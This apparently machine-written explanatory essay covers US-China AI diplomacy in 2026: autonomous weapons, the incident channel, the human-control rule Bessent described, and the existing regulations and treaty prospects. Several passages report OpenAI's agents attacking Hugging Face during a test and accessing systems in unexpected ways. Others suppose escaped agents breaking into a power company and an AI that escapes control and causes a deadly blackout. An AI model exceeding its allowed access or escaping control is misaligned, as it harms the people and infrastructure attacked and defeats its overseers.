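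The United States, Russia and China have all accepted the convention's protocol on blinding lasers. The convention's members agreed on it in 1995, before such lasers had become common weapons. It forbids countries to use these lasers or transfer them to others, but it does not forbid developing them.

China has taken a similar position on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch listed it among the 40 supporters of a new law, with the note "on use only". In a 2018 position paper, China described the weapons it had in mind as impossible to switch off once started, indiscriminate in their attacks, and able to learn to do things people did not expect. Few commanders would want such a weapon, so a ban on using it would barely restrict China and would leave it free to develop the autonomous weapons that armies do want.

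### What the two militaries are building

On 30 September 2026, Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American military's use of AI and drones, according to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026). US policy already did not require a person to approve each target. A Pentagon directive revised in 2023 calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander may meet this requirement by deciding where and when to switch a weapon on. In June 2026, Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills to preserve human judgement and accountability as the military adopts AI, but Congress has passed neither.

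Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, that China's military also wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before an enemy does. Liao is one outside analyst, and China publishes little about how its forces use AI, but the motive he describes would apply to any army. If one side's machines can find and attack a target in seconds, an enemy that waits for an officer's approval may lose its weapons before it can fire them.

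This is the military form of Vinge's claim that competition favours the less restricted machine. Evidence for it is limited so far. Activists say that drones able to choose their own targets have struck in some conflicts, but armies have not deployed them widely, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. Armies also have reasons to keep people involved, since a weapon that attacks the wrong target can kill their own soldiers or start a wider war.

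### The September agreement

American and Chinese leaders had already agreed on one limit to military AI. In November 2024, President Joe Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House published a statement saying so. The two governments had also held official talks on AI in Geneva that May. Those were the only such talks until 2026, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*.

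US treasury secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice premier He Lifeng prepared a new dialogue on 20 September 2026. Bessent said afterwards that he wanted the two sides to agree on the leading dangers, such as "uncontrollable agents" or attacks by criminals and other non-state groups. *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months* also reports his plan for an "incident line" between the two governments.

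Xi then visited the White House. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that, in the Chinese account of the meeting on 24 September, Xi proposed that the two countries continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI. President Donald Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

Over the next two days, the two governments published nearly identical texts, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Each government announced a dialogue about the technology's risks and benefits, with another exchange by or in November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House called the technology "Super Intelligence (SI)", while the Chinese text called it AI. Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the dialogue is not specifically about machines that far surpass humans.

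Neither text limits what either country may build or use. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to report. A channel could still prevent a dangerous mistake. If AI agents escaped from an American company and broke into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might mistake the break-in for an attack by the US government. A quick warning could help prevent retaliation if the Americans knew whose agents they were. In July, OpenAI was slow to discover whose agents were responsible.

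American officials stressed that the dialogue would go no further. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before their release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared tests could eventually help the two governments agree about the danger, but Bessent spoke only of exchanging methods, which does not oblige anyone to act on the results.

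### What Bessent said after Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told the television channel CNBC that they had agreed on a rule for military AI. He expressed it in three ways, which The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* quotes:

- Humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes.
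- AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".
- Nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

Taken literally, the first rule would forbid a drone from choosing even one target. The third would allow a general to approve an operation and leave every target in it to machines. The new American command could work much as planned under the third rule, but would have to give up a good deal of its plan under the first. The Czech site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises the same question of whether approving a whole operation would be enough or a commander would have to confirm each attack.

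No written statement from the talks contains the rule, according to VOA. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives the Chinese account, in which Xi said that the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". This wording is broad enough to include weapons but does not mention them. The same day, Xi, Trump and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, declared in writing that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). Xi and Trump may well have agreed on the rule Bessent described, but they did not publish it as they did the statement on nuclear war.

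Neither government has explained how the rule would work or how anyone would monitor it, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out. Monitoring would be difficult because someone watching a drone strike can't see whether an officer approved the target, and a software update could remove the need for approval without changing the drone's hardware. The rule would therefore depend largely on each state's word, as the Biological Weapons Convention does.

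The rule might survive without inspectors because neither Trump nor Xi would want a machine to start a war for him. The pressure to break it would come from officers who have seconds to decide. Liao agrees with the principle, but warns that unless governments define which decisions belong to humans, commanders may come to rely on a machine's recommendations in wartime and make the decisions in name only.

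American diplomats were opposing binding rules on autonomous weapons at a conference in Geneva that ended the day after Bessent's interview. Their position suggests that the United States had the weaker versions of Bessent's rule in mind, although it could consistently oppose a treaty with 128 members and support a narrow understanding with China.

### Limits on use and limits on development

| Date | What the governments said | Form | What it limits |
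|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons | Written statement | Use |
| September 2026 | The two countries will hold a dialogue and open an incident channel | Written texts from both governments | Nothing |
| 16 November 2026 | The United States tightens Chinese access to advanced AI chips | American regulation | China's development |
| 19 November 2026 | AI should always remain under human control | Chinese account of Xi's words | Nothing specific |
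| 20 November 2026 | Humans should be involved in major military actions | Bessent's oral account | Use |

The only limit on development in the table is one the United States imposes on China. The new rule restricts Chinese companies' rental of advanced chips in data centres abroad, which had been a way around the export controls. China's commerce and foreign ministries objected. Bessent said the H200, an Nvidia chip below the company's best, is still the most advanced that Chinese companies can buy with a licence.

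Rules on use can be enough for many weapons, which do little harm until someone decides to fire them, but a superintelligence could do harm before anyone decided to use it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, when nobody had deployed them. Agreement on the use of military AI is therefore only weak evidence that the same governments would accept limits on what their companies build.

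Bessent told CNBC that keeping humans involved had "nothing to do with competition", and said of the race, "We must stay ahead." He thought the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American companies to continue at the frontier. According to Frudd, Bessent added that any AI-based attack came from Chinese models. The attack on Hugging Face, which Bessent had blamed on OpenAI's management two months earlier, shows that this is false.

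Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI [superintelligence] wins". He also said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not ones that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* quotes a White House AI plan that makes "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a matter of national security. In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to coordinate the government's work and keep the country in the lead, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026).

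Xi's published remarks emphasise safety more, but they include no offer to slow Chinese development. Some commentators on each side also distrust the other's interest in talking. Asia Times reports that Chinese state media attributed the American request for talks to fear that China was gaining the upper hand. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, claim that China favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat while the United States complies.

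The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that a government can sign a ban and secretly break it. This is a reason to reject promises that nobody can check, but it doesn't justify rejecting every agreement. The more immediate effect of suspecting a rival of cheating is to reduce trust, and neither the United States nor China seems close to trusting the other enough to stop its own AI development.

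### Companies and politicians who want to slow down

*The AI accord leaves weapons out* (Mahmood, 2026) recounts how the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development of the most advanced models in September 2026. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had set out a plan on 12 September in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the Indian news agency ANI, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, and Elon Musk of xAI posted "Dario is right".

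Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. A company can take that step alone, but the rest of the plan requires rivals to act together. Mahmood describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, made worse by the companies' need for money. He cites a leaked filing showing that Anthropic had an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025. The US government could solve the American part of the problem by binding all the companies at once.

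Bessent answered that AI companies "can slow down anytime they want to". No law prevents them. But although he left restraint to the companies in September, by November he was arguing that the country's defence depended on those companies not falling behind.

On 22 November Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta and had earlier helped write the proposal that states restrain one another by threatening sabotage, published an essay called *Superintelligence is Arriving*. The essay said it was "hard to imagine" humans keeping control of a machine a thousand times more capable than they are in every field. According to Common Dreams, an American site that supports stricter regulation, Wang also urged the industry to question the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable, which Vinge had made in 1993. Wang is in a position to act on his doubts, but Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, pointed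 out that Wang did not say Meta would slow down or that the government should make it do so.

Some members of Congress want to ban superintelligence. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw the development and deployment of superintelligent systems, pause advanced AI development until the government had written safety rules, and create a new department to oversee the technology. After Wang's essay, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a ban and said it "can't wait until 2027". Sanders demanded the same of "the new Democratic majority" elected in November.

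The bill is unlikely to become law soon. Trump opposes anything that would "control or stifle" the technology, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto. An American law also could not bind China, which was McGinnis's objection to a ban by the United States alone. Under Fithian's proposal, which is meant to avoid this problem, the United States would stop training new frontier models and then negotiate a similar commitment from China. This would give China a chance to show that it would stop too, but the United States would lose some of its lead if China did not.

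### What existing rules require

The main rules now in force or about to take effect set conditions for developing or selling AI, but none of them makes it illegal to build a superintelligence.

| Rule | Main requirements for the most advanced models | Consequences of breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord, September 2026 | Internal controls, a team to monitor safety, an outside auditor and an independent board committee | None in law |
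| European Union's AI Act | Test models, reduce serious risks, protect models from theft and report serious incidents | Fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's law, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety plan and report serious incidents | Fines of up to $1 million for each violation |
| New York's law, in force from January 2027 | Publish a safety plan and report serious incidents within 72 hours | Fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeated violations |

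Trump signed the accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September, and called it morally binding. It is voluntary, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving it legal force. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials and the companies set dates on 3 December for carrying it out. The companies agreed to hire an auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also agreed to announce how they would make sure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". OpenAI's agents had accessed systems in unexpected ways in July.

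Mahmood complains that the accord leaves out autonomous weapons. The European law similarly exempts AI made or used only for military purposes. Governments have therefore regulated their companies more than their armies, even though the military race is their usual reason for refusing to regulate further.

The European law prohibits some uses of AI, such as giving people social scores that lead to unjustified treatment. It also lets officials restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model that poses a serious risk. But it doesn't limit how capable a model may be. Its extra duties for powerful models begin at 10^25 FLOP of training, ten times the level at which the draft treaty on superintelligence would make most training illegal. Developers may exceed the European threshold if they do the required safety work. In July 2026 the National Law Review reported that the EU had postponed the law's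 rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028.

These rules could still make a later ban easier to enforce. Governments would learn from auditors and incident reports what companies are building, and officials need to know a project exists before they can decide whether to stop it. The American and Chinese governments are not yet well equipped for this. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an American system for testing models' cyber abilities as voluntary and incomplete, with several agencies competing to lead it. In China, many ministries have a say, but none has clear authority to judge the risks of the most advanced models.

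### Why arms-control negotiators expect no treaty

Jeremie and Edouard Harris run Gladstone AI, which wrote a report on catastrophic AI risk for the US government in 2024. They have since interviewed leading arms-control negotiators and published the result as *Arms control negotiators think there won't be a U.S.-China AI treaty*. In an interview with them, the podcaster Liron Shapira summarises their conclusion as no treaty if things continue as they are.

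Jeremie Harris calls a treaty a "non-starter" because it would need a two-thirds majority in the Senate. He also says that the United States lacks the technology to verify with confidence that China had stopped.

The first reason applies only to a formal treaty, and American presidents have made many international agreements that were not treaties. One of these, which Congress approved by ordinary majorities in 1972, froze the number of American and Soviet long-range missiles. But a later president can abandon such an agreement more easily than a treaty, so it would give China less assurance. The second reason is more serious because it applies to any agreement. Scher and colleagues are more optimistic that inspectors could find large data centres, though they agree that some of the technology for monitoring chips is still years away.

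Another explanation, from Mahmood, is that rivals limit important weapons only when they are about equally strong, or when the weaker side has given up hope of winning. He writes that American AI companies are, by some estimates, six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, and that American policymakers want to extend the lead to as much as two years before they negotiate. They hope China would then accept a deal to avoid a worse one later. But China might instead conclude that the United States wants a permanent lead, and put more effort into its own chips.

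The 1963 test ban is a partial exception to his rule. Both countries gave up testing in the atmosphere even though the United States had several times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union. But underground testing let the United States keep its lead and the Soviet Union try to catch up, whereas a ban on superintelligence would allow neither.

Other analysts also expect something less than a treaty. Asia Society predicts at least one to two years of work that will not produce a single arms-control agreement. Before the September summit, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, did not expect a treaty but saw an opportunity to discuss how humans might lose control of advanced models. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the free-market R Street Institute, supports talks and voluntary norms but opposes any binding commitment because China might not honour it.

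British prime minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to agree on common AI safety standards at a summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which retells a Politico report. He would need the consent of the United States, which has asked the G20 not to govern AI.

### Whether a crisis would change their minds

The Harris brothers think a disaster, which they call an "AI Chernobyl", could produce the agreement that ordinary diplomacy can't. In Jeremie Harris's example, an AI system that has escaped human control leaves 93 million people without electricity for a month, and two million die. He expects Trump would then deal directly with Xi.

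Geopolitechs likewise argues that governments have usually agreed to control new technologies after frightening events rather than after long debate. Its examples include the Cuban missile crisis, which came less than a year before the test ban. It describes Claude Mythos, a powerful model from Anthropic, as an important reason AI safety returned to the American-Chinese agenda in 2026.

The attack on Hugging Face is a less convincing example. According to Asia Times, the first report that the two governments were planning a dialogue came on 21 July, the same day OpenAI admitted responsibility for the attack, so planning must have begun earlier. The attack may have made the talks more urgent, but they produced a channel for discussing such incidents and no limit on the machines that cause them.

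Shared fear might lead both countries to slow down even without a disaster. Mahmood reports that China's top intelligence official has called AI a serious threat to the Communist Party's rule. A government that feared losing power to its own machines would have a reason to hold back regardless of what the United States did. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) argues that a slowdown is unlikely but does not rule it out.

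A crisis could also make agreement harder. If an American power grid failed and investigators found a Chinese model on its computers, Washington might suspect an attack, and officials who already blame Chinese models for such attacks would be quick to believe it. The incident channel might help, but only if each side believed the other. Even if both leaders accepted that the disaster was an accident and wanted to stop, each would have to know that the other had stopped. Inspectors cannot set up the necessary monitoring in a few days, so an emergency deal would depend on work the two governments had already done.
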